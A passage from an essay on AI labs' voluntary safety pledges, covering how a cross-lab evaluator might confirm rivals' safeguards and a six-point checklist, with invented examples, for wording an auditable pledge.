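Rivals' safeguards are harder to check, because an evaluator who has worked at several labs owes each of them confidentiality. The labs could let such an evaluator disclose only whether every competitor meets an agreed standard. With so few labs, a "no" might reveal who had fallen short, and any lab with a weakening condition could use it as an excuse to lower its own safeguards. The evaluator could therefore announce a "yes" but otherwise say nothing. Silence wouldn't prove that a competitor had failed, because it could also mean that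 the evaluator didn't know. A "yes" could bring strengthening conditions into force, such as Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors. The evaluator would still need enough access at every lab, including those that have never let anyone in.

### A checklist for an auditable pledge

Whether others can check a lab's pledge depends mostly on how the lab words it. The right-hand column of this table shows a pledge like the 14-day wait, rewritten to be easier to check. The lab, dates and numbers are invented.

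| What to include | What it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A dated baseline | Claiming credit for what the lab had already planned | "Under our plan of 1 March, new models wait 10 days for security tests before research use." |
| A measurable trigger | Arguing afterwards about whether the pledge applied | "The wait applies to any model that scores at least 5 points above our previous best on a named index." |
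| A named decision-maker | Leaving nobody responsible | "The safety officer decides whether the trigger is met, and publishes the reasons within 7 days." |
| A default under uncertainty | Using ignorance of rivals as an excuse | "We will wait 14 days. We will wait 60 unless an evaluator confirms that a rival is waiting less." |
| An expiry date | Letting an experiment fade away unnoticed | "This pledge lasts until 31 December 2027. The board will publish its decision on renewal by 1 November." |
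| Outside access to the plan | Relying on the lab's memory of what it intended | "An evaluator may read the plan and the usage logs, and publish whether we kept to them." |

The fourth line affects the lab's obligations most, because it keeps the 60-day wait in force when the lab can't tell what its rivals are doing. A lab may have good commercial reasons to prefer a 14-day default, but it should have to choose it openly.

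An expiry date gives a lab a respectable way to drop a promise that has become inconvenient. But little stops a lab from dropping a voluntary pledge before then, as Anthropic's frequent revisions of its policy show. With a fixed date, people outside the company at least know when to ask about renewal.

Some labs will refuse to fill in all six lines, since a precise pledge is easier to break than a vague one. If a lab will accept only one, that line should probably be outside access to the plan. The lab can tighten a loose trigger or name a decision-maker in the next version of the pledge, but it can't later show an evaluator what it intended before it made the pledge unless someone kept a dated copy of the plan.
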